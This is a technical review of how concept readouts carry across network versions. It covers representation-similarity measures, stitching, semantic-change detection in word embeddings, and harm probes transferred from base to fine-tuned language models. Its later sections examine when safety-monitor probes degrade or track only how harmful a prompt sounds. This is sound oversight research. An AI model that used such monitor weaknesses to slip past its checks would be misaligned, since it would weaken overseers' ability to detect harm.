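In an earlier paper, *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) proposed removing the influence of the images by calculation, because two images with similar pixels usually produce similar activations in a network's first layers, whatever the network does. CKA was 0.99 when they compared the first layers of two networks whose weights they had disrupted with random noise, but only 0.95 for a trained network and a fine-tuned copy of it, which should have more in common.

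The correction uses a third table, K₀, of similarities between the raw images. It replaces each network's table K with K − αK₀, choosing α to make the remainder as small as possible, and computes CKA on the remainders. The two disrupted networks then scored 0.43 and the related pair 0.72, which is the expected order. In a larger test, the corrected score distinguished all 50 related pairs from random networks in each of the first four blocks, but almost none in the remaining four.

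The correction cannot detect a replacement that leaves the activations on the anchor set unchanged, because K, α and the remainder also stay the same.

RSA, CKA and Procrustes similarity describe how a whole population of neurons separates inputs, but not how the individual neurons divide up the work. Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) criticise this omission in *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*. They trained small digit classifiers with and without an extra penalty that pushed each hidden neuron to specialise in one digit. Accuracy was about 98.5% either way. They then measured how similar each kind of network was to the ordinary ones, over 20 training runs.

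| Measure | Ordinary networks | Specialised networks |
|---|---|---|
| RSA | 0.958 | 0.961 |
| CKA | 0.976 | 0.976 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.950 | 0.941 |
| Similarity of neuron organisation | 0.958 | 0.502 |

The differences in the first three rows are not statistically significant. For the last row, Bertram and colleagues treated each neuron as a point whose coordinates are its responses to the inputs, and compared the shapes of the resulting point clouds. They propose this comparison as a complement to the usual scores.

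The last row is not a good test for replaced concepts, because both kinds of network classify digits from the same images and nothing suggests that either switched to another cue. Rotating a layer's activations also mixes its neurons together and can change the shape of the cloud, but it preserves every concept. On heavily blurred digits, the ordinary networks were right 31.8% of the time and the specialised ones 28.2%, a difference that bears more directly on what they compute. However, it is small and appeared only on inputs unlike the training data.

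Scores also give unequal weight to concepts that a network uses equally. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained networks to report two independent properties of a list of 32 binary digits. The easy property was the value of one digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks reported both perfectly on new lists, but the easy property accounted for far more of the variance in the layer before the output. A plot of the two directions of greatest variance showed two clusters, which depended only on the easy property.

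In the earlier ten-coordinate example, ripeness had little variance by assumption. Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that training often gives little variance to concepts that are hard to compute. A network that infers ripeness from several cues may represent it with much less variance than redness, so losing ripeness would barely change a score. The gap narrowed when the networks learned the hard property first, so two networks can compute the same properties and still differ in their geometry.

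### Fitting the map on inputs that one network treats alike

Changing the inputs is more promising than correcting the score. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg, 2026) fits the map on images that look quite different but produce nearly the same activation in the sender. If the two networks rely on the same features, the receiver should also respond similarly to these images. The procedure has four steps.

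1. Take a training image and record the sender's activation at the layer where the networks will join.
2. Start from random noise and adjust its pixels over 200 small steps, until the sender's activation almost equals the recorded one.
3. Run this synthetic image through the receiver alone, and train the stitch so that the joined network reproduces the receiver's response.
4. Test the joined network on ordinary images, and measure how closely its class probabilities agree with the receiver's.

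Suppose the sender relies on a coloured pixel that marks cats. A synthetic image with that pixel can produce the sender's "cat" activation even if the rest is noise. The receiver, which relies on the animal's appearance, does not respond to this image as it would to a cat, so the stitch never learns to connect the two representations.

Athanasiadis and colleagues joined four senders to the same CIFAR-10 network: the network itself, a copy trained from a different random start, a copy that learned its features without labels, and a network trained on images with a coloured pixel that predicted the class. With ordinary stitching, all four agreed closely with the receiver when joined at deep layers, even when the stitch was trained without labels to match the receiver's activations directly, which is how one would fit an alignment map. With the synthetic images, the pixel network's agreement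 soon fell to chance as the join moved deeper. The other three declined in the expected order, with the identical network highest.

A second experiment tested whether the stitch uses cues that neither network has learned. The sender had trained on ten ImageNet classes, and the experimenters added class-specific pixels to the CIFAR-10 images only while fitting the stitch. They then swapped the pixels between classes and measured the drop in agreement. Ordinary stitching used the pixels whichever way the stitch was trained. With synthetic images, the drop was much smaller and often close to zero.

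The remedy works only if the receiver's responses guide the stitch's training. Training on the true labels doesn't help, because each synthetic image has the same label as its original and almost the same activation in the sender. Replacing one with the other therefore changes almost nothing for the stitch.

Athanasiadis and colleagues also had no independent standard of true similarity, and judged the results by whether they followed the expected order. They tested only image classifiers. With one large transformer, a version of the method that matches output probabilities failed the basic check of joining the network to itself properly. The procedure also adjusts pixels by small amounts, which is not directly possible with text because it consists of discrete tokens.

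A low score does not prove that a concept has changed, because two networks can track the same concept and still ignore different irrelevant details. Even networks that differ only in their random initialization therefore agree imperfectly. A researcher would need to measure the agreement between such networks as a baseline before interpreting the score between two checkpoints.

The same idea can help to test a carried readout. Let x and z be two inputs with the same activation in the new checkpoint. The carried readout must give them equal scores, because it depends only on that activation. If the old readout w scored them differently, the whole difference comes from the map's misfit r:

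w·h(x) − w·h(z) = w·r(x) − w·r(z).

No other readout of the new activations at that layer, even a nonlinear one, could reproduce both old scores, so the new checkpoint has discarded something there that the old readout used. A researcher can search for such pairs without labels and without guessing what the substitute is. But an image generated from noise may not resemble any real fruit, in which case its old score may not mean much.

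### The arithmetic of disagreement inputs

In these experiments, mismatches come to light when the cues conflict, for example when an image lacks the telltale pixel or has the pixel of another class. Such images are disagreement inputs, like the ripe green pear. Random sampling is an unreliable way to obtain them. Suppose 1% of all inputs are disagreement inputs and we draw 200 anchors at random. Each anchor has a 99% chance of being an ordinary input, so the probability that the set contains no disagreement input at all is

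0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.134.

About one anchor set in seven would then be unable to separate the two concepts, whatever measure we used. We would need 299 anchors to bring this probability below 5%, or 2,995 if only one input in a thousand is a disagreement input.

A few chosen inputs can do much better. Suppose a readout tracks either ripeness or redness, though imperfectly. A ripe green pear scores high with probability 0.9 if the readout tracks ripeness and 0.1 if it tracks redness. A high score then multiplies the odds in favour of ripeness by 0.9/0.1 = 9. Five independent results that all favour ripeness multiply the odds by

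9⁵ = 59,049,

so someone who began with even odds should now hold odds of about 59,000 to 1. Someone who began at 100 to 1 against ripeness should hold odds of about 590 to 1 in its favour. If one of the five results had gone the other way, the factor would be 9⁴/9 = 729, which is still strong evidence. An ordinary ripe tomato scores high under either hypothesis, so it multiplies the odds by 1.

The figure of 59,000 depends heavily on the five results being independent. Five photographs of the same pear provide little more evidence than one. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that a fault in the test, such as brighter lighting for the ripe fruit, makes all five results favour ripeness whatever the readout tracks. The probability of five favourable results is then about 0.59 if the readout tracks ripeness and 0.01 if it tracks redness, so the factor drops from 59,000 to about 59. After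 the first few inputs, varying the kind of fruit, the lighting and the source of the photographs is therefore more useful than adding more of the same.

The odds also compare only the two hypotheses we started with, ripeness and redness. If every ripe fruit in the test is soft and every unripe one is hard, a readout of softness predicts the same five results as a readout of ripeness. The test can therefore rule out redness without changing the odds between ripeness and softness.

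### Finding the inputs and labelling them

We chose the green pear because we already suspected colour. Smith and colleagues could do the same because they had added the colours themselves. Dujmović and colleagues point out that with natural images and large networks, the experimenter may not know what the confound is, and it may be present throughout the dataset. They know of no statistical method that can completely eliminate confounds in that situation.

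Test inputs that vary in many ways at once can rule out some substitutes without anyone having to name them. Suppose there are 1,000 substitutes for ripeness, and each agrees with it on a test fruit with probability one half, independently for each fruit. After ten fruits, on average about one substitute would still agree with ripeness on all of them, and after twenty, about 0.001. Real substitutes are harder to eliminate because they usually agree with ripeness far more than half the time. Getting close to these figures would require images of unusual varieties, altered colours and odd settings, which may be so unfamiliar to the network that its scores on them become erratic.

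Another way to find candidates is to run both checkpoints on a large pool of unlabelled photographs and select those on which the old and carried scores differ most. If 1% of 100,000 photographs are disagreement inputs, there are about 1,000 to find, and a person needs to examine only the largest discrepancies. This requires that the developer kept the old checkpoint and that the pool contains the right kind of fruit, such as green pears or blackberries. The method would also miss a problem present from the start, because a readout that already tracked redness in the old checkpoint would produce no discrepancy.

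Even a large discrepancy does not show which score is right. If the two scores differ on a green pear, someone has to taste it or measure its sugar to find out whether it is ripe. In the digit experiments, the experimenters already had the labels because they made the images and knew the digit and colour of each. For a concept such as "this request is harmful", people have to supply the labels, and they may well disagree on the cases where two candidate concepts differ.

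The test needs perhaps a few dozen labels, while refitting a probe might take thousands. Having another model supply them would save effort, but if that model learned about fruit from the same tomatoes and cherries, it may also have learned redness instead of ripeness. It would then label the red, unripe blackberry as ripe, and the carried readout would pass the test by making the same mistake.

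## Word meanings over time: separating rotation from change of sense

Linguists who use computers to track changes in word meaning face a similar problem, but they can have people read old and new sentences and judge whether a word has changed its sense. Researchers usually lack such an outside check for a network's internal directions.

The methods represent each word by a vector computed from the words that occur near it. They rely on the *distributional hypothesis* that words with similar meanings occur in similar contexts. For example, "plum" and "cherry" both occur near "ripe" and "jam", so their vectors are similar. A researcher can train one set of vectors on texts from the 1900s and another on texts from the 1990s, then compare a word's two vectors. But the axes are oriented arbitrarily in each training run, so even a word that kept its meaning can get a very different vector.

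### Aligning two decades

In *Diachronic Word Embeddings Reveal Statistical Laws of Semantic Change*, Hamilton, Leskovec and Jurafsky (2016) trained separate word vectors for each decade and removed the arbitrary rotation between decades before comparing words. They used six collections of English, French, German and Chinese texts, the longest covering 200 years. Their comparison has three steps.

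1. Collect the vectors of the whole vocabulary in one matrix for each period.
2. Find the rotation or reflection that brings the first matrix as close as possible to the second, which is the same fit that Procrustes similarity uses.
3. Apply it to each word's old vector and measure the cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle) to the word's new vector. A large distance counts as a change of meaning.

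In the 1900s, the word "wanting" mostly meant "lacking", as in "the education system is wanting". Its nearest neighbours among the word vectors were "lacking", "deficient", "lacked", "lack" and "needed". By the 1990s it mostly expressed desire, as in "I've been wanting to tell you", and its nearest neighbours were "wanted", "something", "wishing", "anything" and "anybody". If "lacking" and "deficient" kept their meanings, the rotation moves their old vectors close to their new ones, and it moves the old vector for "wanting" to the same region. The new vector for "wanting" is among words about desire. Measured by the distance between its rotated old vector and its new one, "wanting" was among the ten words that changed most in English fiction.

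Hamilton and colleagues checked this list against dictionaries and earlier research, and judged seven of the ten changes to be real. "Romance" was on the list only because the covers of novels sometimes carry advertisements. A different way of computing the vectors put "male" among the top ten. Writers had begun to use the word in discussions of gender equality, but its meaning had not changed.

### When most words move together

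The fit minimises the total misfit over the whole vocabulary, so a shift shared by most words counts as rotation. Interpreting the remaining distance as a change of meaning therefore assumes that most words kept their meaning.

A small example shows what happens when this assumption fails. Suppose each word's vector has two numbers, which measure how often the word occurs near words about taste and near words about colour, relative to the average. Ten words have vectors of length 1 that point in evenly spaced directions. Between two periods, nine of the vectors turn by 40° in the same direction and the tenth stays where it was. On these axes, we could see directly that nine words had changed. But suppose we have only vectors from two separate training runs and must align them first. The best rotation angle φ maximises the sum of the cosines of the remaining angles,

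9 cos(40° − φ) + cos φ,

which gives φ ≈ 36.2°. The arbitrary rotation between the two runs adds to this angle and cancels out of the results. After alignment, the nine words that changed appear to have turned by only 3.8°, while the one that stayed appears to have turned by 36.2°.

| Words that really turned by 40° | Their apparent turn | Apparent turn of the other words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 36.2° | 3.8° |
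| 5 of 10 | 20° | 20° |
| 9 of 10 | 3.8° | 36.2° |
| All 10 | 0° | – |

If all ten words turn together, the alignment removes the whole shift and no change appears. A better fitting procedure would not help, because nine words turning by 40° while the tenth stays could produce exactly the same vectors as the tenth turning by 40° the other way while the nine stay. We can tell these cases apart only by assuming that most words kept their meaning.

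When words change in unrelated directions, their effects on the fit mostly cancel out, so many words can change without distorting the map much. But Hamilton and colleagues' aligned vectors have 300 dimensions, enough for a rotation to turn a few axes without moving the others. If a group of words is almost alone in using some dimensions, most of the words in that group must therefore stay stable for the map to be accurate in those dimensions. The alignment map for the ten-coordinate fruit network went wrong in the same way, even though nine of the ten coordinates had not changed.

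### Corpora in which nothing changed

The method also measures change where there was none. Hamilton and colleagues had used it to propose two laws: frequent words change meaning more slowly than rare ones, and words with many senses change faster than words with few. In *Outta Control*, Dubossarsky, Grossman and Weinshall (2017) tested whether these patterns would appear in texts where no word had changed meaning.

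They built two control corpora from English fiction. For the first, they shuffled short passages from 1900 to 1999 among the decades, so that every "decade" contained passages from the whole century. For the second, they drew 30 random samples from books published in 1999. A word's vectors can differ between these samples only by chance.

The average change was smaller in the shuffled corpus than in the real one, so the method detects some real change. But the average in the shuffled corpus was still clearly above zero, and the correlation between a word's frequency and its apparent change was almost the same (−0.748 in the real corpus and −0.747 in the shuffled one). In a regression, frequency explained 67% of the variation in the real corpus and 56% in the shuffled one. Adding the number of senses raised these figures only to 68% and 60%.

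One reason is that a rare word's vector depends on few sentences, so chance affects it more. Compressing the word counts into 300 numbers also distorted rare words more than frequent ones. Dubossarsky and colleagues concluded that the frequency law is largely an artefact of the models, and that the apparent effect of having many senses is largely an artefact of frequency. The survey *Diachronic word embeddings and semantic shifts* (2018) called the existence of such laws an open question.

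A shuffled corpus shows how much change the method reports when there is none, but it doesn't show which changes the method misses. If 90% of words shift together and the alignment removes that shift, their change scores in the real corpus may be no higher than in the shuffled one.

### Comparing periods without alignment

Alignment is unnecessary if every axis has a fixed meaning. Hamilton and colleagues also tried vectors with one entry for each context word, which measures how much more often than chance a word occurs with that context word. These vectors were much less prone to the frequency artefact in Dubossarsky and colleagues' single-year samples (a correlation of −0.295, compared with −0.793 for the compressed and aligned vectors). However, they were poor at finding real changes. Only one of the ten words that moved most had clearly changed meaning.

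Dubossarsky and other colleagues later proposed *temporal referencing* in *Time-Out* (2019). This method trains a single model on the texts of both periods and adds a period label only to the words under study. "Wanting" in the 1900s and "wanting" in the 1990s become two separate items, while context words each keep one vector for both periods. The two vectors for "wanting" need no alignment because they lie in the same space.

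In *Simple, Interpretable and Stable Method for Detecting Words with Usage Change* (2021), Gonen and colleagues instead compared each word's neighbours. They listed the words closest to a target word in each period and counted how many appeared in both lists. A small overlap suggests that the word's usage has changed. For example, the two lists of five neighbours for "wanting" have no word in common. They found this method considerably more stable than the alignment-based one, and it required less tuning and filtering of words.

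Neither method can detect a shift that a whole neighbourhood of words makes together. If every word for taste became a word for colour, the words would still be neighbours and still occur in each other's contexts. Both methods avoid the errors of a fitted map, but they still need reference words that keep their meaning. One team in a 2020 competition chose these reference words explicitly, describing each word by its distances from a set of stable "pivot" words. Only the pivots then have to be stable, and people can check them one by one.

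### Asking people

Linguists and computer scientists organised that competition to test such methods against human judgements. In *SemEval-2020 Task 1*, Schlechtweg, McGillivray and colleagues (2020) chose 156 words in English, German, Latin and Swedish and two periods for each language, such as 1810–1860 and 1960–2010 for English. For the three modern languages, they sampled up to 100 uses of each word from each period. Native speakers rated pairs of uses on a scale from 1 (unrelated meanings) to 4 (identical meanings). An algorithm then grouped the uses into senses, and the researchers counted how often each sense occurred in each period.

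They give the word "cell" as an illustration:

| Sense of "cell" | Chamber | Biology | Phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier period | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Later period | 4 | 11 | 18 |

Participants had to decide whether each word had gained or lost a sense, and to rank the words by how much the proportions of their senses had changed, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. "Cell" gained a sense and scored about 0.60. The German word "Eintagsfliege", which means a mayfly or a passing fad, scored 0.66 without gaining or losing a sense. It had two main senses in both periods, but the rarer one became by far the more common. A single average vector for each period would move for both words, so it could not distinguish a new sense from a change in the proportions of existing ones.

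In the first task, the best of 33 teams averaged 68.7% accuracy over the four languages, compared with 57.6% for always answering "no change". The winners (Pražák, Přibáň and colleagues, 2020, *UWB at SemEval-2020 Task 1*) fitted a linear map from the old period's vectors to the new period's and measured the cosine between each word's mapped and new vectors. The second task used a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and about 0 for a random one. The best team averaged 0.527 with Procrustes alignment, and a team that used temporal referencing came second with 0.518, so avoiding alignment made little difference. Many systems still predicted more change for rare words, even though the organisers had chosen words for which frequency was a poor guide to change.

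These results are now mainly of historical interest. Later methods use a language model to compute a separate vector for each occurrence of a word. The same model processes old and new sentences, so all the vectors already lie in one space. The highest score on the English ranking in 2020 was 0.436. *Improving Interpretability of Lexical Semantic Change with Neurobiological Features* (2026) lists 0.757 for the model XL-LEXEME and 0.774 for a later method, SDML. XL-LEXEME was trained on sentence pairs labelled by whether a word has the same sense in both. BERT without such training reached 0.645 in the same paper, so much of the improvement seems to come from human labels rather than better geometry.

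Periti and Tahmasebi (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison of Contextualized Word Embeddings for Lexical Semantic Change*, warn that scores from different studies are often not comparable. Their own score for XL-LEXEME on English is 0.886, but they gave the model the same sentences that people had rated, and the benchmark's word list has since changed. They also could not explain why one study reported 0.706 for plain BERT when most others reported 0.4 to 0.6 under similar conditions.

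How the distances are combined also matters. The usual measure averages the distances between all old and new uses, which can hide a new sense that occurs in only a few sentences. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Rethinking Metrics for Lexical Semantic Change Detection*, instead match each old use with one new use, starting with the closest pair, and average the distances within pairs. With XL-LEXEME, after reducing the number of dimensions, this raised the average correlation across seven languages from 0.635 to 0.694.

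These scores come from short lists of words that researchers chose in advance, about half of them because dictionaries suggested a change. Umarova, Lee and Kim (2025), in *Current Semantic-change Quantification Methods Struggle with Discovery in the Wild*, instead searched whole vocabularies and asked people to check the 15 highest-scoring words. On the English competition texts, 11 to 14 of the 15 had changed meaning, depending on the method. On posts from an online forum for Liverpool Football Club supporters, written only a few years apart, 3 to 8 had.

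Umarova and colleagues also tried a separate null control for each word. They shuffled the word's uses between the two periods many times and kept the word only if its real change was larger than chance would explain. On the football forum, this raised the number of correct words one method found from 3 to 8. But in another test on the same forum, the control rejected 4 of the 15 words that people had rated as the most changed.

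Their discussion of the footballer Fernando Torres is close to the distinction between replacement and belief change. When Torres left Liverpool for a rival club, supporters began to write about him in different contexts, and the vector for "Torres" moved. The name still referred to the same man, but people said different things about him. The methods measure contexts, so they cannot distinguish replacement from belief change, and Umarova and colleagues removed proper names from the lists by hand.

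Human judgements also contain errors. Phan-Tat, Heylen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Evaluator*, point out that the correlation between annotators in the 2020 competition was only 0.52 to 0.60, and that a single person judged each Latin word. They also found strong evidence that the meaning of the German word "Seminar" had shifted from a university department to a course, although the official labels record no gained or lost sense and rank it 39th of 48 for degree of change. Schlechtweg and colleagues had listed "Seminar" among the German words that the participating systems ranked least accurately. Because its official rank is so low, the systems must mostly have predicted more change than the labels recorded, and some of them may have been right.

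### From words to directions

Null controls can also be used with checkpoints of a single network. A researcher can continue training the old checkpoint on more of its original data, in several random orders, and measure how much the carried ripeness scores vary between the resulting networks. A change after the real update is evidence of replacement only if it clearly exceeds this variation. This control is less clean than a shuffled corpus, because more training on the same data can still change what a network computes. The researcher should also run it separately for each concept. Apparent change in words depended heavily on their frequency, and a readout for a concept that appears in few examples is likely to be noisier too.

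Researchers can also compare readouts without an alignment map by looking at the inputs that score highest on each. Umarova and colleagues showed annotators a group of sentences from each period and asked whether the word's main sense differed. Researchers could similarly show people the 20 fruits that score highest on the old readout and the 20 that score highest on its suspected successor. This comparison is useful only if the pool of fruits contains disagreement inputs.

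Outside labels are the most valuable part of the linguists' approach, but they also take the most work. Schlechtweg and colleagues' annotators spent about 1,000 hours on 156 words. Readouts also lack a natural set of uses to judge. The uses of the word "wanting" are the sentences that contain it, but a readout gives every input a score, so someone must decide which inputs to examine.

The best current methods for detecting changes in word meaning have no direct equivalent for comparing checkpoints. They can run one fixed model on texts from both periods because only the texts have changed. Between two checkpoints, the network itself changes while the inputs stay the same.

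The largest difference is that a word has an identity we can observe, its spelling, and an internal direction does not. We know from the spelling "wanting" which vector in the 1990s to compare with the old one. The alignment predicts where that vector should be if the meaning has not changed, training on the new texts shows where it is, and the distance between the two is the evidence of change. For an internal direction, the alignment map predicts where the ripeness readout should be in the new checkpoint, but the network contains no second vector marked "ripeness" to compare with this prediction. The researcher can instead compare old and carried scores on shared inputs, or refit a readout with labelled fruit and compare it with the carried one. In the second case the labels identify the vector to compare, as the spelling does for a word, provided that they cover some green pears or blackberries.

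## Readouts carried from one version of a language model to the next

A *base model* is a language model that has only learned to predict text. Developers usually train several successors from it. An *instruction-tuned* successor has learned to answer requests as an assistant, and a *distilled* one has trained on text written by a stronger model. Nobody chooses which concepts this training changes, whereas Smith and colleagues chose which cue their digit networks learned. Researchers therefore have to infer what happened to a readout from its scores, its angle to a refitted readout, and the inputs that activate it.

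### One probe, eight successors

Tsatsos trained a harm probe on each of four base models and applied it unchanged to two successors of that model, one distilled and one instruction-tuned. This is equivalent to using the identity map to align the base model's representations with the successor's. It is a reasonable choice because the successor's training starts from the base model's weights, so the coordinates should still roughly correspond.

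Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts were written to include alarming words. For example, one is about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program, and its unsafe counterpart is about how to kill a person. Tsatsos divided the prompts into eight groups by type, trained the probes on seven groups and tested them on the eighth, and repeated this for each group.

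The results use *AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen safe one. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. The angle in the table is between the two models' *safety directions*, which each point from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one.

| Base model | AUC on base | Distilled: angle | Distilled: AUC change | Instruction-tuned: angle | Instruction-tuned: AUC change |
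|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 34.9° | −0.003 | 33.6° | −0.006 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 35.1° | −0.011 | 24.2° | +0.017 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 31.2° | +0.003 | 17.4° | +0.027 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 30.5° | +0.010 | 17.1° | +0.006 |

The probes ranked prompts about as well on the successors as on the base models, and the angle did not predict how much their performance changed. The largest change, a gain of 0.027, occurred at one of the smallest angles. On a second set of prompts that the probes had never seen, AUC changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

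Tsatsos's results do not rule out small losses. One confidence interval extends to a loss of 0.045, and the intervals are too narrow because the eight rounds of testing share most of their training data. Probes trained afresh on the successors also did slightly better than the base probes did on the base models, so a base probe whose AUC is unchanged on a successor can still do slightly worse than a probe trained on that successor. The study covers two lines of base models and one recipe for distillation. Duan, by contrast, found that fine-tuning often damaged monitors.

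Some updates change a model's activations so little that they hardly test a probe. In a preliminary run, Tsatsos tried probes on models trained from the same base models as the distilled ones, but by reinforcement learning alone. The probes kept working, but the activations had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.9998 with the base model's, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models.

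### Baselines for a measured angle

An angle of 35° is hard to interpret without knowing how far other directions turned. Tsatsos built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. Thirty-five of the labels came from the 35 ways to split the eight prompt groups into two sets of four, with each label recording which set a prompt belonged to. The other three labels were whether the prompt began with "How", whether it contained a capitalised word after the first, and whether it was longer than the median.

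Distillation turned the safety direction and the control directions by similar amounts. The safety direction turned slightly more than the directions from all 35 group splits in three model families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth, and the cosines differed by about 0.01. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family. The angles are therefore no evidence that distillation affected the representation of harm in particular, but they don't rule out a change of concept, which could go undetected among turns of this size.

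Sampling noise also produces an angle, because two estimates of a direction from different examples will differ even within one network. A *split-half* check measures this difference by estimating the direction separately from each half of the examples and comparing the results. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026) did this with about 250 pairs of sentences per concept. In seven models the cosine between halves averaged 0.970, which corresponds to an angle of 14°. In an eighth, Gemma-2-2b, it was only 0.760, or about 41°. With estimates that noisy, a measured turn of 35° between two versions could be entirely noise. Tsatsos also used split halves to correct for noise, which changed the cosines in that study by at most 0.03.

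Henry studied how directions turn from layer to layer within one network. Across 493 combinations of model and concept, the average cosine between a concept's direction at the start and end of the layers where it takes shape was 0.285, or about 73°. Henry notes that the noise check used the layer where the signal is strongest, so noise probably accounts for more of this turn than the check suggests. The cosines also ignore sign, so a direction that swapped "ripe" with "unripe" would count as not having turned.

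The angle also depends on how each coordinate is scaled. A few coordinates in a language model's activations have very large values, so they dominate a cosine computed from the raw values. In one of Tsatsos's model families, the raw cosine varied from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which prompts were left out. Tsatsos therefore divided each coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model before measuring angles.

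### How much a turn should cost

We can calculate how much accuracy a probe should lose if rotation is the only thing that goes wrong. Suppose the probe's scores for safe and unsafe prompts follow two normal distributions with the same spread σ, and their means lie d′σ apart. The number d′ is the *class separation*. If we draw one prompt of each kind, the difference between their scores has mean d′σ and spread σ√2, so

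AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

Suppose the prompts of each class form a round cloud in the successor's activation space, and the old probe points at an angle θ to the line between the two centres. Projecting the clouds onto the probe's direction multiplies the distance between the centres by cos θ. The spread stays the same because a round cloud is equally wide in every direction. The old probe should therefore achieve cos θ times the separation of the successor's own probe.

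For the distilled models, this predicts a share of 82% to 86%. Tsatsos measured 98%, 88%, 92% and 95%, 6 to 16 percentage points more than predicted, but the uncertainty is large enough that the interval includes the predicted value in three of the four families. For the instruction-tuned models, two shares were above the prediction and two were below it. Tsatsos calls the pattern exploratory.

Even the full predicted loss would look small in AUC. If the successor's own probe has an AUC of 0.93, an old probe 35° away from it would still have an AUC of about 0.89.

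The prediction can also fail in either direction, because real clouds aren't round. Suppose the safety direction turns from one coordinate towards another, the two vary independently within each class, and their spreads are s₁ and s₂. Compared with the best linear probe in the successor, the old probe keeps a share

1/√(1 + (s₁/s₂)² tan²θ).

If the old and new coordinates are equally noisy, this share is cos θ, or 82% at 35°. At the same angle, it rises to 94% if the new coordinate is twice as noisy as the old one, because even the best probe gains little from the new coordinate, and falls to 58% if the new coordinate is half as noisy. Tsatsos suggests a related reason for the high shares, which is that part of the turn lay in directions the probe's weights do not respond to.

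### Prompts that only sound harmful

A probe that still separates XSTest's two classes may not be detecting harm. To find out what the probes detect, Tsatsos tested them on OR-Bench's 1,319 benign prompts that sound harmful and 655 toxic prompts, plus 500 ordinary instructions. The base probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sound harmful, 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts, and at most 3% of the ordinary instructions. On the distilled models, the same probes flagged 38% to 68% of the benign prompts that sound harmful.

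One explanation for the increase is that distillation adds a constant to every probe score, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold. The probe flags prompts that score above zero, so it would flag more of them while their ranking stayed the same. Suppose the scores are normally distributed, the AUC for separating toxic prompts from benign ones is 0.70, and the probe flags 35% of the benign prompts and 64% of the toxic ones. Adding half a standard deviation to every score raises these figures to 55% and 80% without changing the AUC. The measurements fit this explanation because the AUC changed by only −0.015 to +0.042 on the distilled models. When the benign prompts' scores rose, the toxic prompts' scores must therefore have risen too, on the whole.

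The base probes already flagged about a third of these benign prompts, which a shifted threshold doesn't explain. Raising the threshold would remove false alarms, but the probes would also miss more toxic prompts. The better explanation is that, from the start, the probes responded partly to how harmful a prompt sounded. They separated toxic prompts from ordinary instructions with an AUC of 0.944 to 0.998, but their AUC was only 0.669 to 0.840 when the benign prompts also sounded harmful. A classifier given only the text reached 0.640 on that comparison. The probes do detect more than keywords, because on XSTest they beat the best text classifier by 0.15 to 0.20.

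The third possibility is that distillation changed the concept, for instance by making the direction respond more to sensitive topics and less to what the user wants to do. A set of prompts that varies wording and harm independently would help to separate the three explanations. We could then fit each version's scores with

score ≈ c + a·(sounds harmful) + b·(is harmful),

where each bracket is 1 or 0. A shifted threshold changes only c. A readout that tracked apparent harm all along has a large a in both versions. If distillation changed what the readout tracks, the ratio of a to b changes. XSTest and the ordinary instructions supply three of the four kinds of prompt, but someone would have to write harmful requests in bland words. These would serve as disagreement inputs.

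A change in how many prompts a probe flags is weak evidence about the model, because a change of prompts alone can cause it. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of XSTest's unsafe prompts, the base probes caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts on the same model.

### Larger angles in a vision model

*What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* (Nolting, Schild and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger turn in a study of gorilla photographs. The study fine-tuned DINOv3, a general-purpose vision model, to recognise individual gorillas. This training pulls pictures of the same animal together in activation space and pushes pictures of different animals apart, without using labels for sex or age. Probes could still predict an adult gorilla's sex from the fine-tuned model with an AUC of up to 0.91, on animals that neither the model nor the probe had seen. Probes on the original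 model did about as well, so fine-tuning had not created this information.

Nolting and colleagues trained separate probes for sex on the two versions and compared their directions. The cosine similarity between them fell from about 0.95 in the first layer to 0.25 in the last. Because a low cosine alone does not show that the two versions differ in function, they also applied each probe directly to the other version. The probes still worked through most of the network and got worse only near the output. In the middle layers, probes for age transferred better one way than the other.

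The two probes are also more alike than a cosine of 0.25 suggests, since two random directions in the 768-dimensional activation space typically have a cosine of about 0.04. Some of the difference between the probes may come from the fitting, because a probe can weight redundant information in many ways. Tsatsos makes the same point about the weights of refitted probes. Splitting the gorillas into halves and fitting a probe to each would show how much this matters here.

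The angles and the successful transfers don't establish that the probe detects sex. The images that most influenced it came disproportionately from blackbacks, which are maturing males, and they scored between adult females and silverbacks, the fully mature males. Nolting and colleagues interpret the scores as a gradual biological axis, so the probe seems to track visible signs of sex that develop with age. Their maps of which parts of an image mattered showed that the probe sometimes relied on a female's nursing infant. If both versions of the model represent infants, this shortcut would transfer as easily as the concept of sex. An image of a female without an infant, or of a male next to one, would be a disagreement input.

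### The same directions on different inputs

In these studies the direction moved, but the probe mostly kept working. *Feature Drift* (Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which the directions stay fixed but the inputs that activate them change.

A *sparse autoencoder* learns a dictionary of directions, called *features*, and approximates each activation as a weighted sum of a few of them. In one study, researchers trained dictionaries of 65,536 features, using 100 at a time, on six base models at three depths, then applied them to the chat models derived from those base models. The share of variance left unexplained rose by only 7 to 8 percentage points, and most of the increase came from the switch to conversational text rather than the switch of model.

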